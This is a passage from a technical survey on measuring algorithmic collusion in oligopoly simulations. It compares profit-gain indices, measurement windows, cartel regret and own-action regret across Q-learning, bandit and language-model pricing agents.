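The choice of window also matters in markets that never settle. Suppose joint output in the running duopoly rises by one unit each period from 18 to 24, as the firms try to outsell each other, and then drops back to 18. The profit gain is 0.64 over the whole seven-period cycle, but 0.95 over the first three periods and 0.29 over the last three. The window should cover many cycles or a whole number of them, and researchers should report that the market was cycling, since no single price represents it.

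### Which periods to count

Most studies measure outcomes at the end of a run. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, call this evaluation in the limit and distinguish it from online evaluation, which counts every period from the start. Evaluation in the limit leaves out whatever the programs lose during exploration, while they try out prices.

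The profit gain at the end of a run can differ widely from the average over the whole run. Suppose the two programs in the running duopoly each choose whole-number outputs from 0 to 18 at random for the first fifth of a run. Their profit gain in that phase averages −0.67. If they then settle on a combined output of 21 units, the profit gain is 0.75 at the end of the run and averages 0.47 over the whole run.

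The end of the run is the natural period to measure when studying where learning leads, but measuring what a firm would gain by adopting the software, or what buyers pay in the meantime, requires the whole run. The choice of period also affects how firms would set up their programs. Carissimo and colleagues had two rival designers choose the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor for their own Q-learning programs, with each designer's payoff equal to average profit over all 40,000 rounds. When each designer chose the best settings against the other's, prices ended up noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. A designer whose payoff depended only on the final rounds would have less reason to limit exploration.

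Garra and *Collusion Risks* also use different measurement windows, which is a second reason not to compare their figures directly. Garra uses the last 50 of 300 periods. *Collusion Risks* averages all 300, so its figure includes any time the models took to raise prices from their starting point near Nash.

A late window works only if the market has stopped changing by then. Before the main experiment, Lee ran some markets for 300 periods. In those with four copies of one model, periods 151 to 200 gave almost the same results as periods 251 to 300. In the main experiment, switching from the last 50 periods to the last 100 changed most averages by no more than a few hundredths. The exception was the market with one seller from each provider, where only five of the 20 runs had settled and the profit gain went from 0.02 to 0.15.

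When programs never stop exploring, researchers must also choose whether to count the effects of that exploration. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) studies programs that always draw their prices partly at random. To evaluate them, Frick stops their learning and has each charge the average price it would have drawn. This removes the profit lost to random variation, so the result describes the strategy the programs learned, not the profit they earned while learning it.

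### Whose profits to count

Two firms can split a joint output of 21 unequally, leaving one worse off than at Nash. If one makes 8 and the other 13, the price is still 19 and the joint profit gain is still 0.75, but the firms earn 120 and 195. Each would have earned 144 at Nash and 162 at an equal split of the cartel's profit, so their separate profit gains are −1.33 and 2.83.

Language models have produced markets of this kind. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), prices in markets with firms run by GPT-4 were on average 12 to 32 percent above the Nash price. The larger firms produced less than their Nash quantities, while the smallest produced more, took advantage of the high price and earned more than twice its Nash profit. All the firms gained, but a joint profit figure would not show how unevenly the gains were split.

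(A percentage above Nash is yet another scale, and it has no upper benchmark. In the running duopoly, 12 percent above Nash would be a profit gain of 0.54 and 32 percent would be 0.98, because the cartel's price is only 37.5 percent above Nash.)

Lee found a similar split between models. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the joint profit gain was 0.73, with 0.59 for Gemini and 0.87 for DeepSeek. Gemini opened at a high price and kept prices high, while DeepSeek charged about six cents less and took the customers. An authority that looked for the firm with the largest profit gain would therefore pick out a DeepSeek seller, which was following Gemini's lead on price.

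Some theorists look at the firm that gains least. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, build their index on the lowest discounted profit of any firm, expressed per period:

(lowest profit − lowest Nash profit) / (average profit per firm at the joint maximum − lowest Nash profit)

The index suits their learning rule, in which firms with low profits are the most likely to try something new, so the market tends to settle where the lowest profit among the firms is highest. If the index is positive, every firm earns more than the lowest Nash profit. When the firms are equal, this means they all gain from the high prices, which is a stricter condition than a positive joint profit gain. In the 8-and-13 example, the minimum index is −1.33.

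The minimum index is harder to interpret when firms are unequal. In the duopoly with unit costs of 1 and 5, Nash profits are 205.4 and 106.8, and the maximum joint profit is 380.25. If the firms earn 220 and 120, the joint profit gain is 0.41 but the minimum index is only 0.16. The minimum index could reach 1 only if the firms split the maximum joint profit equally, which here would require a side payment.

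For most purposes the joint figure is the right one to lead with, because it shows how much the firms have gained together. When firms differ in cost, size or software, the separate figures are also needed.

### Comparing different markets

Profit gains are not directly comparable across markets, even though the measure always runs from 0 to 1 between the two benchmarks, because the distance between the benchmarks can differ. In the running example, adding firms lowers the Nash price while the collusive price stays at 22, so the gap between the two prices widens.

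| Firms | Nash price | Price at a profit gain of 0.75 | Profit gain at a price of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.00 | 19.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 13.00 | 17.50 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 11.20 | 16.60 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 9.14 | 15.57 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 7.27 | 14.64 | 0.83 |

Six firms with a profit gain of 0.75 charge 15.57, less than two firms charge when they do not collude at all. Buyers would therefore prefer the market with the higher profit gain. The last column shows that the same price, joint profit and buyers' surplus can give any profit gain from 0 to 0.83. The profit gain doesn't rank markets by how well they serve buyers, because it measures how far firms have moved from their own competitive outcome.

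This matters for a long-standing finding about people. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined earlier experiments with two of their own, which had 368 participants, and found that tacit collusion declines from two firms to three and again from three to four. Adding firms changes the benchmarks and the rewards for colluding, so the difficulty of coordinating in larger groups may not be the only reason for the decline.

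Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, varied the number of firms while holding the benchmarks fixed. They did this by making each rival's output affect a firm's price more when there were fewer rivals. A rival's output had three times the effect of the firm's own output in a duopoly, 1.5 times with three firms and the same effect with four. The collusive, Nash and Walrasian outputs were therefore 10, 16 and 20 units per firm in every market, and the profit at each benchmark was also the same across markets. With the benchmarks fixed, the number of firms no longer affected average output or profit. But choices varied more in smaller markets, so a larger share looked collusive and a larger share looked competitive.

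In their duopoly, each firm earns 530 when both make 10 units, but averages 546 if one makes 8 while the other makes 16 and they swap every period. Since each firm earns 386 at the Nash equilibrium, this cycle would give a profit gain of 1.11. A value above 1 indicates that the researcher's collusive benchmark, here an equal split in every period, is not the true joint maximum.

Comparisons between price-setting and quantity-setting markets are riskier still. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* applies one profit index to both. It first divides all profits by what each firm would earn under monopoly to put them on a common scale, but this division cancels out of the index. In the paper's price-setting duopoly, which has no production costs, monopoly profit is almost three times Nash profit. In its Cournot market with two firms, monopoly profit is only 12.5 percent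 above Nash. An index of 0.5 therefore means that profits are 98 percent above Nash in the price-setting market and about 6 percent above Nash in the Cournot market.

The profit gain becomes unstable when the two benchmark profits are very close, because it divides by the difference between them. Suppose the two firms in the running example sell different products, so that an extra unit from one lowers the other's price by only 0.1. Each firm then earns 293.9 at Nash and 294.5 at the collusive outcome. An error of 1 percent in measured profit would move the profit gain by 4.4, compared with 0.08 in the original duopoly and 0.005 with ten firms. When the gap is small, it is better to report the change in profit itself, with the price index as a supplement.

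### Recent values

The studies below all use the logit market, though Lee's has four firms and the others two.

| Study | Sellers | Measure and window | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick | Two neural-network learners | Profit, end of about 50,000 periods | 100 | 0.10 to 0.60, mean about 0.30 |
| Lee | Four copies of one language model | Profit, last 50 of 200 periods | 20 per market | Claude 0.79, Gemini 0.72, DeepSeek 0.24, GPT −0.15 |
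| Lee | Two or four different models | Profit, last 50 of 200 periods | 20 per market | −0.11 to 0.92 |
| Garra | Two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 | Price, last 50 of 300 periods | 7 per prompt | 0.57 and −0.17, depending on the prompt |
| *Collusion Risks* | Two copies of a small DeepSeek-R1 model | Profit, all 300 periods | 20 | 0.44 |
| Lee and Park | Two copies of Gemma-9B | Profit, last 50 of 300 periods | 5 | −0.15 without interference |

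Frick's programs use soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network estimates how profitable each price will be and another chooses the price. The training rewards some randomness so that the program keeps learning. Unlike a Q-learning program, it can set any price within a range, and each experience also changes its estimates for similar prices. It needed about 50,000 periods, compared with around a million for Q-learning.

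The profit gains are modest, though, and well below the 70 to 90 percent in early Q-learning work. Only about one run in ten exceeded 50 percent, and the mean is below the 40 percent that Frick gives as a benchmark for uniform pricing. Because profit rises quickly as prices move above the Nash level, a small price increase is enough for a gain of 30 percent. Two firms would reach it with a steady price of about 1.56, only a fifth of the way from the Nash price to the collusive one.

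In Lee's results, the outcome depended heavily on which models shared a market. Gemini opened every run at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped reacting, so the market tended to stay where it was. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together reached 0.92, more than either model reached when it competed only with copies of itself. Two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers reached 0.33, and a market with one seller of each kind reached 0.02.

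The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence for any particular pair is weak, because no pair's change from the uniform markets remained significant after a correction for testing seven mixtures. The drop in the market with all four models is better supported, because it was almost the same size in both batches and remained significant after the correction on one of Lee's two tests.

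## Measuring regret against the cartel's profit

The profit gain is the share of a cartel's extra profit that the firms captured. Cartel regret is the amount they missed, added up over every period of a run. When the duopoly in the running example settles on 21 units, it earns 315 a period, 9 less than a cartel would, so its cartel regret grows by 9 every period.

Taywade and colleagues used this measure in their 2022 study of bandit learners and called it joint cumulative regret. Their programs are simple by today's standards, but the study is still useful because it reports output, profit and regret for the same markets, with 2 to 100 firms. Readers can therefore check what regret adds to output and profit.

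### The 2022 bandit study

The researchers first tried two other standard bandit methods, but one failed to settle and the other needed starting beliefs about the market that the firms would not have. They therefore built on epsilon-greedy, which here chooses at random a tenth of the time. They compared the plain rule with two of their own versions, which gradually shorten the list of quantities to choose from.

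In the bucket method, which the paper calls hierarchical learning, the program divides the quantities into three ranges and treats each range as a single option. When it picks a range, it produces a quantity chosen at random from it. Once it has settled on one range, it divides that range into three and repeats the process until it can divide no further. In the elimination method, the program starts with every quantity on the list. Once it has settled on one, it keeps that quantity and its neighbours, up to a quarter of the list on either side, and drops the rest. It repeats this until three or fewer quantities remain.

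The researchers ran each market 100 times and took the average of the last 100 steps as the outcome.

| Market | Plain epsilon-greedy | Elimination | Buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 firms, v = 40, c = 4 | At Nash | Between Nash and collusive | Same, but closer to collusive |
| 3 to 6 firms, v = 40, c = 4 | Between Nash and Walrasian | Between Nash and collusive | Same, but closer to collusive |
| 2 firms, 50 to 500 possible quantities | Slightly above Nash output | Mostly at Nash | Somewhat below Nash output |
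| 20 firms, v = 1,000, c = 20 | Between Nash and collusive | Between Nash and collusive | Same, but closer to collusive |
| 40 firms, same demand and cost | At Nash | Between Nash and collusive | Same, but closer to collusive |
| 60 to 100 firms, same demand and cost | At or slightly above Walrasian output | Between Nash and collusive | About the same as elimination |

The paper calls an outcome collusive if output lies anywhere between the Nash and collusive levels, so the label would cover a duopoly that makes 23 units as well as one that makes 18. Full collusion was rare. Random variation in demand made no significant difference to output or profit, although the paper cites earlier work by Hansen and colleagues that found noise pushes prices towards the Nash level.

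In the small markets, the bucket method had the lowest cartel regret, elimination had the second lowest, and plain epsilon-greedy had far more than either. With 20 or more firms, the bucket and elimination methods had almost the same regret.

### Why the researchers chose the cartel

Taywade and colleagues wanted a standard that stays fixed while each firm's best quantity keeps changing. They reasoned that firms always seek the maximum profit and can reach it only by forming a cartel.

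This argument is wrong because a firm's interest differs from the group's. A member of a cartel can earn more by cheating, so its share of the cartel's profit is the wrong target for a program that tries to maximize its own profit. Own-action regret is also easier to calculate than it looks, because a simulation records every rival's output and the researcher can use that record afterwards.

A joint standard is normal elsewhere in bandit research. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) covers problems in which several players choose among the same options, such as radio devices choosing channels, and lose out when they collide on one. Regret there is the highest total reward the players could expect, minus the reward they collected. *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited* (2017) breaks this regret down into time spent on poor channels, time when good channels stood empty, and collisions. The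 players are in effect a team, and their success harms nobody outside it, whereas a cartel profits at the expense of buyers.

### What the measure adds up

With equal costs and linear demand, a period's regret depends only on joint output. Joint profit traces the parabola described earlier, which peaks at the collusive output, Q_C, and its distance below the peak is the regret:

regret in one period = w(Q − Q_C)²

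In the running duopoly, this regret is (Q − 18)², which is 0 at the collusive outcome, 36 at Nash and 324 at the Walrasian outcome. Similarly, Wu and Zeevi note that the regret of a single seller learning what to charge often reduces to the squared distance from the monopoly price, and cartel regret treats the whole market as one such seller.

The formula holds while the price is positive. In the study, the price cannot fall below zero, so if the firms make more than 40 units, they sell them for nothing and lose the 4 that each unit cost. Regret is then 324 + 4Q, which is less than the formula would give.

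Over a fixed window, average regret is the collusive profit minus the average profit. Dividing it by the distance between the two benchmark profits gives

average regret / (collusive profit − Nash profit) = 1 − Δ

At 21 units, 9/36 is 0.25, so the profit gain is 0.75. This second formula doesn't depend on linear demand, so it also works in the logit market. If a study reports the profit gain for a given window, the cartel regret for that window adds no information. The raw total also depends on things that have little to do with collusion, such as the length of the run and the size of the market.

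Unequal costs add a second term. If firm 2's unit cost is higher than firm 1's, a cartel would make everything at firm 1, so every unit made at firm 2 wastes the difference:

regret in one period = w(Q − Q_C)² + (c2 − c1)q2

Here Q_C is the output firm 1 would choose as a monopolist, and q2 is firm 2's output. Taywade and colleagues report outputs and profits for duopolies with unequal costs, so we can split the regret. The caption of their results table gives v as 1,000, but the numbers fit v = 40. With costs of 1 and 2, for example, the table lists Nash outputs of 13.3 and 12.3, while v = 1,000 would give 333.3 and 332.3. The rounded figures below are for costs of 1 and 5, where Q_C is 19.5.

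| | Joint output | Regret per period | Due to production at the dearer firm | Due to average output | Remainder, mainly variation in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 24.7 | 68 | 41 | 27 | 0 |
| Plain epsilon-greedy | 24.8 | 92 | 45 | 28 | 19 |
| Elimination | 22.4 | 63 | 40 | 8 | 14 |
| Buckets | 21.0 | 55 | 34 | 2 | 19 |

Firms using the bucket method came within 1.5 units of the cartel's output, but their regret was only about a fifth lower than at Nash. Most of the remaining regret came from the higher-cost firm staying in business. Buyers would hardly notice the difference from a cartel, since the price was about 19.0 and a cartel would have charged 20.5.

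### Longer runs have more regret

Suppose one pair of firms in the running duopoly plays the Nash quantities for 300 periods, and another pair makes a total of 21 units per period for 1,500 periods. The first pair's cartel regret is 300 × 36, or 10,800, and the second's is 1,500 × 9, or 13,500. The second market is more collusive but has more regret because it ran for five times as long. Over 1,500 periods, the first pair's regret would have been 54,000.

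This matters for the 2022 study because its runs had no fixed length. In the small markets, the bucket method took about 300 steps on average and elimination about 650. Taywade and colleagues note that their charts of regret and run length look very similar, and they give the shorter runs as one reason for the lower regret.

The stopping rule explains much of the difference in length. Under the bucket and elimination methods, a phase ended once the program had exploited the same option 100 times in a row. Three rounds of dividing by three reduce the 41 quantities to one or two, so the shortest possible run is about 300 steps. The plain program had to exploit the same quantity 1,000 times in a row, so its runs took at least about 1,100 steps, including random choices, however quickly it learned. The researchers set the higher threshold because the plain program chose from the full list of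 quantities and needed longer to settle on one.

For example, suppose two plain programs choose 9 units each from the first period, apart from the tenth of their choices made at random. They would lose about 41 a period to exploration, and by the earliest point at which they could stop, their regret would be about 46,000. A market that ran for only 300 periods could lose 153 a period and have no more total regret. A steady loss of 153 means an output of 30.4 and a price of 9.6, far below the Nash price of 16. Ranked by total regret, this highly competitive market would tie with a pair of programs that had learned the full cartel output.

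Among the larger markets, the one with 20 firms ended up collusive under plain epsilon-greedy but had more regret than markets with more firms and more competitive outcomes. Taywade and colleagues explain that firms in the 20-firm market had more profitable quantities to choose from, so they took longer to settle.

When all runs are the same length, lower regret means higher joint profit. In *Using Non-Stationary Bandits for Learning in Repeated Cournot Games with Non-Stationary Demand*, Taywade, Harrison and Goldsmith (2022) ran every simulation for 100,000 steps and measured regret by how far the results were from the collusive outcome.

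Total regret over the whole run can still be useful to a firm deciding whether to adopt the software, because it includes the money lost during learning. For this purpose, regret must be totaled over the same number of periods for every method, including those after the method has settled. A method that settles in 300 steps and then plays Nash for years is costly for the firms, even though its total regret was small when it settled.

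### Exploration can cost more than competition

The figure of 41 a period comes from two firms that each normally make 9 units but choose a random quantity from 0 to 40 a tenth of the time. In 81 percent of periods neither firm explores, and they lose nothing. In 18 percent one explores and the average loss is 210, and in 1 percent both explore and the average loss is 351. The average over all periods is 41.3, more than the 36 that two firms lose by steadily playing Nash. The exploring firms' profit gain would therefore be −0.15, even though both programs have learned the cartel quantity.

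The loss from exploration grows with the square of the distance from 9 units. A firm that tries 10 units costs the pair only 1, whereas one that tries 30 costs them 441. By the end of a run, the bucket and elimination methods explore only a few neighbouring quantities, so they lose very little profit from exploring, while the plain program keeps trying all 41 quantities.

This may have made plain epsilon-greedy look more competitive than it was. When both firms had a unit cost of 2, they averaged 12.7 units each, which is the Nash quantity, but earned about 152 each instead of the Nash profit of 160, a profit gain of −0.44. Random choices between 0 and 40 average 20 units, so a firm that averages 12.7 overall must usually choose about 12. Two firms that usually made 12 units, but chose randomly a tenth of the time, would average 12.8 units and earn about 149 each, which is close to the reported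 result. Without exploration, they would earn 168 each, a profit gain of 0.38. Exploration alone could therefore make a mildly collusive result look less profitable than Nash, although outputs varied too widely between runs to prove that the plain programs had learned to restrict output.

Taywade and colleagues also found that higher exploration rates increased regret but left the final outcomes much the same. Wu and Zeevi, who study own-action regret, separate an "exploration tax" from the regret due to learning. A researcher can do the same for cartel regret by calculating the regret of the quantities the programs rank highest and separately reporting the regret added by random choices.

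### Larger markets have larger losses

Regret is an amount of money, so it grows with the market. In one set of experiments, Taywade and colleagues gave two firms between 50 and 500 possible quantities and raised v, the price at which demand falls to zero, in line with the number of quantities. Regret rose with the number of quantities, even though the number of steps hardly changed. They concluded that having more viable choices leads to more regret. But raising v alone increases the loss at the Nash outcome from 59 to 6,834 a period, a factor of 116, so regret would have risen steeply even if the firms had been equally collusive in every market.

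The number of firms has a similar effect. With equal costs and linear demand, the loss per period at Nash is

(v − c)²(n − 1)² / [4w(n + 1)²]

With v = 40 and c = 4, regret at the Nash outcome grows by 36 per round for two firms and by 165 for six, more than four times as fast. Dividing regret by the difference between the benchmark profits removes this effect of scale, but also turns regret back into the profit gain.

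If demand changes during a run, the benchmark has to change with it. In one pattern used by Taywade, Harrison and Goldsmith, the intercept of the demand curve drops from 40 to 20 a third of the way through, recovers halfway through, and drops again for the last quarter. With an intercept of 20 and a cost of 4, a cartel makes 8 units and earns 64. Against the old benchmark of 324, firms behaving as a perfect cartel would appear to fall short by 260 a period.

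Even with the right benchmarks, high-demand periods dominate total regret. Collusive profit exceeds Nash profit by 36 when demand is high and by about 7 when it is low. If the firms played Nash throughout, the high-demand periods, which make up seven twelfths of the run, would account for 88 percent of the regret. A program that colluded only when demand was low would hardly reduce its total, so it helps to report regret separately for high and low demand.

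Random demand makes regret unreliable over short windows. In the study's noisy markets, the price is multiplied by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. At the collusive output, this gives each period's revenue a standard deviation of about 40 or 79, both larger than the gap of 36 between the collusive and Nash profits. Regret measured against the fixed collusive profit of 324 will therefore be negative in many periods. The noise averages out over a long run, and a simulation can easily avoid it by calculating regret from expected profits.

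### Low regret is good for firms and bad for buyers

Bandit researchers normally want regret to be low. Taywade and colleagues write that the bucket method has the best joint cumulative regret, and they recommend their methods partly because cheaper exploration makes them more practical for firms. This is a fair way to rank the methods for firms, but the ranking for buyers is often the reverse. If the duopoly cuts output from 24 units to 21, regret falls from 36 to 9 a period and the firms gain 27, but buyers lose 67.5.

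High regret also does not mean that buyers are well off. The formula squares the distance from the collusive output, so joint outputs of 12 and 24 both give a regret of 36, even though the price is 28 at the first and 16 at the second. A chart of cartel regret therefore needs a chart of output or price beside it.

### Random choices can look like a cartel

Cartel regret can also be low because of the quantities the researcher allows. In the markets with 20 firms, v is 1,000, c is 20 and each firm can make from 0 to 50 units. A cartel would make 490 units in total, and the firms would make 933 at the Nash outcome. Twenty firms that choose at random make 500 on average, which is close to the cartel's total.

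Their output varies with a standard deviation of about 66 units, so they earn about 4,400 less per period than a cartel would. That is about 2% of the loss at Nash, which is about 196,500, so firms that had learned nothing would have a profit gain of 0.98.

The Nash quantity, about 47 units per firm, is close to the top of the allowed range, so nearly every mistake or random choice reduces output and moves the market towards the cartel's result. If all 20 firms had learned their Nash quantities but still explored a tenth of the time, joint output would average 890, which would be collusive by the paper's definition.

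In larger markets the bias is in the opposite direction. With 100 firms, the Nash quantity is just under 10 units per firm, but a random choice averages 25. The tenth of choices made at random add 250 units to the market, about a quarter of the Walrasian output of 980. This may help explain why plain epsilon-greedy was collusive with 20 firms but produced slightly more than the Walrasian output with 100. Taywade and colleagues say that the method begins to break down above 80 firms. The change in results as firms are added may therefore reflect the fixed range of 0 to 50 as well as any real difficulty in colluding. Reporting the regret of random play on the same range for each market size would help separate these two explanations.

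### What vanishing regret proves

If average cartel regret shrinks towards zero over a long run, joint output must be close to the cartel's in almost all periods. In the running duopoly, each period in which output is at least d units away from the cartel's 18 (for d up to 22) adds at least d² to total regret, so the share of such periods cannot exceed the average regret divided by d². If average regret is 1, output can be six or more units away from 18 in at most one period in 36. Those outputs include the Nash level and everything above it.

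The converse does not hold, because programs that have learned the cartel's quantities still cannot reach zero average regret if they never stop exploring a wide range, as the loss of 41 a period shows. Total regret also rises steadily when firms have settled at the Nash outcome, so a steady rise does not mean that the programs have failed to learn, although it would in an ordinary bandit problem.

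Vanishing regret also doesn't show how the firms reached the cartel's output. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) gives an example using upper confidence bounds (UCB), a method that scores each action by its average result so far, plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and picks the one with the highest score. It makes no random choices, so identical copies in a market without noise receive the same profits and always charge the same price. Neither copy ever observes the profit from undercutting the other, and the highest price looks best to both. In a simulation with 100 possible prices, the programs learned to charge the maximum. Buyers in that market must buy, so the maximum is also the collusive price on the list, and the programs' cartel regret there is zero. They reached it without intending to collude and without any way to punish a rival.

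In the same market, epsilon-greedy programs that explored at a constant rate tended to price near Nash, while those that gradually explored less generally charged more. Taywade and colleagues found that reducing exploration over time made no difference in their Cournot markets, so how much the exploration schedule matters seems to depend on the market.

The bucket method can also restrict output without a threat. If both firms in the duopoly settle on the lowest of the three ranges, roughly 0 to 13 units, neither can return to a higher quantity, whatever it learns later. Their combined output then can't exceed about 26 units.

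A market can have zero cartel regret even if one of its firms is doing badly or choosing poorly. If one firm makes all 18 units and the other makes none, the market has no cartel regret, but the idle firm could earn 81 by making 9 units. Even when both make 9, whether a firm is wrong to pass up the gain from cheating depends on how its rival would respond, which cannot be inferred from joint profit.

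## Measuring each firm's regret against its own alternatives

Own-action regret looks at each firm separately and takes its rivals' actions as given. In the running duopoly, a firm's best response to a rival that makes r units is (36 − r)/2, and its profit falls with the square of the distance from that quantity. If it makes q units, its regret for the period is therefore

(best response − q)²

### Three sets of alternatives

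A firm's regret depends on which alternatives the researcher allows. Let π(a, r) be the firm's profit when it takes action a and its rival takes action r, and let a_t and r_t be their actions in period t.

best-response regret = sum over t of [ max over a of π(a, r_t) − π(a_t, r_t) ]

external regret = max over a of { sum over t of [ π(a, r_t) − π(a_t, r_t) ] }

swap regret = max over f of { sum over t of [ π(f(a_t), r_t) − π(a_t, r_t) ] }

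In best-response regret, the alternative action can change every period, while in external regret it stays the same for the whole run. In swap regret, f is a replacement rule, such as "make 11 units whenever you made 9, and change nothing else". Replacing every action with the same one is also such a rule, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret. No rule can earn more than a best response in every period, so best-response regret is never smaller than swap regret. External regret can be negative, because a firm that reacts well to its rival may earn more than any fixed action would have.

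The table gives one firm's regret per period for three patterns of play in the running duopoly.

| Pattern of play | Best-response | External | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms always make 9 | 20.25 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| The firm always makes 12 while its rival alternates between 6 and 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The firms alternate between 9 and 15, one making 9 whenever the other makes 15 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

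When both firms keep their quantities constant, the three measures agree. In the second pattern, the firm could have earned more only by anticipating its rival's moves, and best-response regret counts this as a loss. In the third pattern, the firm's choices are correlated with its rival's. Whenever it makes 9, its rival makes 15 and the best response is 10.5. Replacing 9 with 10.5 and 15 with 13.5 would therefore have earned the firm more than alternating did, although no single quantity would have.

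External regret in a linear Cournot market takes only two averages to calculate. A fixed quantity's average profit depends on the rival's output only through its average, so in the running duopoly

external regret per period = [(36 − rival's average output) / 2]² − firm's average profit

The same method works when costs differ. For firms with unit costs of 1 and 5, the averages that Taywade and colleagues published give a combined external regret of about 19 per period under plain epsilon-greedy, 21 under elimination and 34 under the bucket method. These are lower bounds because the method allows each firm only one replacement quantity across all 100 runs. The bucket method did best by cartel regret and the plain rule did worst, but the bucket method did worst by external regret because it left the firms with the most to gain from choosing differently.

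### Distance from Nash without direction

| Joint output, split equally | Price | Own-action regret per firm | Cartel regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (Walrasian) | 4 | 81 | 324 |
| 30 | 10 | 20.25 | 144 |
| 24 (Nash) | 16 | 0 | 36 |
| 21 | 19 | 5.06 | 9 |
| 18 (collusive) | 22 | 20.25 | 0 |

As output rises from the collusive level to the Nash level, own-action regret falls and cartel regret rises. A firm that expands from 9 units to 13.5 gains 20.25, but its rival loses 40.5. Own-action regret counts only the firm's own profit, so it is positive if the firm stays at 9, while cartel regret counts both firms' profits, so it is positive if the firm expands. Above the Nash level the two measures move together, because a firm could raise both its own profit and its rival's by cutting back.

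Own-action regret measures how far the firms are from Nash, but not in which direction. Regret per firm is 20.25 both when the price is 22 and when it is 10. One remedy is to report the unsquared gap, which is the best response minus the actual output. At a price of 22 each firm should have made 4.5 more units, and at a price of 10 each should have made 4.5 fewer. The two firms' gaps always sum to 1.5 × (24 − joint output), so a positive sum means that joint output is below Nash.

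Looking at one firm alone is riskier still. Suppose one firm commits to 18 units and the other makes its best response, 9. The price is then 13, below the Nash price. The committed firm earns 162 and has a regret of 20.25, the same as a member of the full cartel. Its rival earns 81 and has no regret. A researcher who looked only at the larger firm's profit and regret would infer perfect collusion, even though buyers pay less than they would at Nash.

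### Regret when firms set prices

Wu and Zeevi prove a similar link for sellers with linear demand. The sellers' combined best-response regret lies between two positive multiples of the squared distance between their prices and the Nash prices, summed over all periods. The multiples depend on demand.

In the duopoly they simulate, a seller's demand is 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's, and there are no costs. The Nash price is 1.56 and the collusive price is 2.08. Applied to this market, their formula gives a total regret between 0.64 and 1.44 times the squared distance from Nash. The ratio is lowest when both prices are above Nash by the same amount, as they are in a cartel.

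In the running example of a Cournot duopoly, where firms choose quantities instead of prices, the ratio ranges from 0.25 to 2.25 and is highest when both firms restrict output equally. When a rival cuts its output, expanding becomes more profitable, so coordinated output cuts leave more regret than uncoordinated output changes of the same size. Coordinated price rises leave less regret than uncoordinated price changes of the same size, because a high price becomes more profitable when a rival raises its own.

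A seller can also score well on regret and badly on profit gain, or the reverse. If rivals price very low, a seller that always makes its best response has no regret but earns little, like the firm above that made 9 units against 18. If rivals price high, or their prices never settle, a seller can earn well above the Nash level while its regret grows every period. Wu and Zeevi report both measures for this reason.

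Exploration adds to the disagreement. Regret can rise steadily even after sellers have found the Nash price. Suppose both sellers in their duopoly centre their prices exactly on Nash but keep varying them randomly, with a variance of 0.05. This lowers each seller's profit by 0.05 per period on average. The gap between Nash and collusive profit is only 0.16, so the profit gain is −0.31. Each seller's regret grows by 0.052 per period, slightly more than its lost profit, because its rival's random changes also move its best response.

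### Sellers that ignore their rivals' prices

Many pricing programs learn only from their own prices and sales. Wu and Zeevi call such sellers oblivious. An oblivious seller fits a straight line to its past prices and sales, works out the most profitable price on that line, and adds a small random change to keep learning. An informed seller does the same but includes its rivals' prices in the model.

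Oblivious sellers can end up at many different price levels. Suppose that whenever one seller's price was a unit higher in the past, its rival's price tended to be r units higher. A seller that ignores its rival attributes the combined effect to its own price. If r is the same for both sellers and stops changing, their prices in the example settle at

2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r)

With r = 0, the price is 1.56, the Nash price. With r = 0.5, it is 1.79. If the two prices have moved in lockstep, r is 1 and the price is 2.08, the collusive price. Each seller then has a profit gain of 1 and a regret of 0.17 per period, but neither can tell from its own data that a lower price would be more profitable. In that data, raising its price seems to lose a seller few customers, because its rival was raising its price at the same time. If the prices have moved in opposite directions, the effect is reversed, and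 with r = −1 they settle at 1.25, below the Nash price.

The demand function does not determine r, so r depends on the particulars of each run. When Wu and Zeevi gave both sellers the same schedule of declining exploration, most runs settled above Nash. When one seller explored much more than the other, the results clustered around Nash and the near-collusive outcomes disappeared.

A seller that explores far more than its rivals learns the true effect of its own price, and its average regret shrinks to zero. The others generally keep losing money. Each seller therefore has a reason to explore more than the rest, and Wu and Zeevi expect this to lead all of them to keep exploring without tapering off. They prove that prices then converge to the Nash equilibrium if exploration is strong enough relative to the effect of rivals' prices. In their simulations, prices converged even when this condition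 failed by one or two orders of magnitude.

They conclude that the high prices of oblivious sellers are better understood as failures to learn than as emerging collusion. They also find that ignoring rivals is a poor strategy, since informed sellers earn the Nash profit in the long run and oblivious ones earn less. The argument requires sellers to keep exploring even when this lowers their current profits. If they cut back, the market could get stuck at any of the possible prices, including the high ones.

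### The equilibria that low regret leads to

A program has vanishing regret, or is a no-regret learner, if its average regret per period shrinks to zero whatever its rivals do. "Regret" here usually means external regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews what happens when every player in a game uses such a program. Two generalizations of Nash equilibrium describe the outcome, and both allow the players' actions to be correlated.

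Suppose a mediator draws a pair of outputs at random from a distribution both firms know, and privately tells each firm its own output. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each firm, after hearing its instruction, can do no better than follow it. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if each firm, before hearing its instruction, can do no better by committing to a fixed output than by promising to follow the instruction. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

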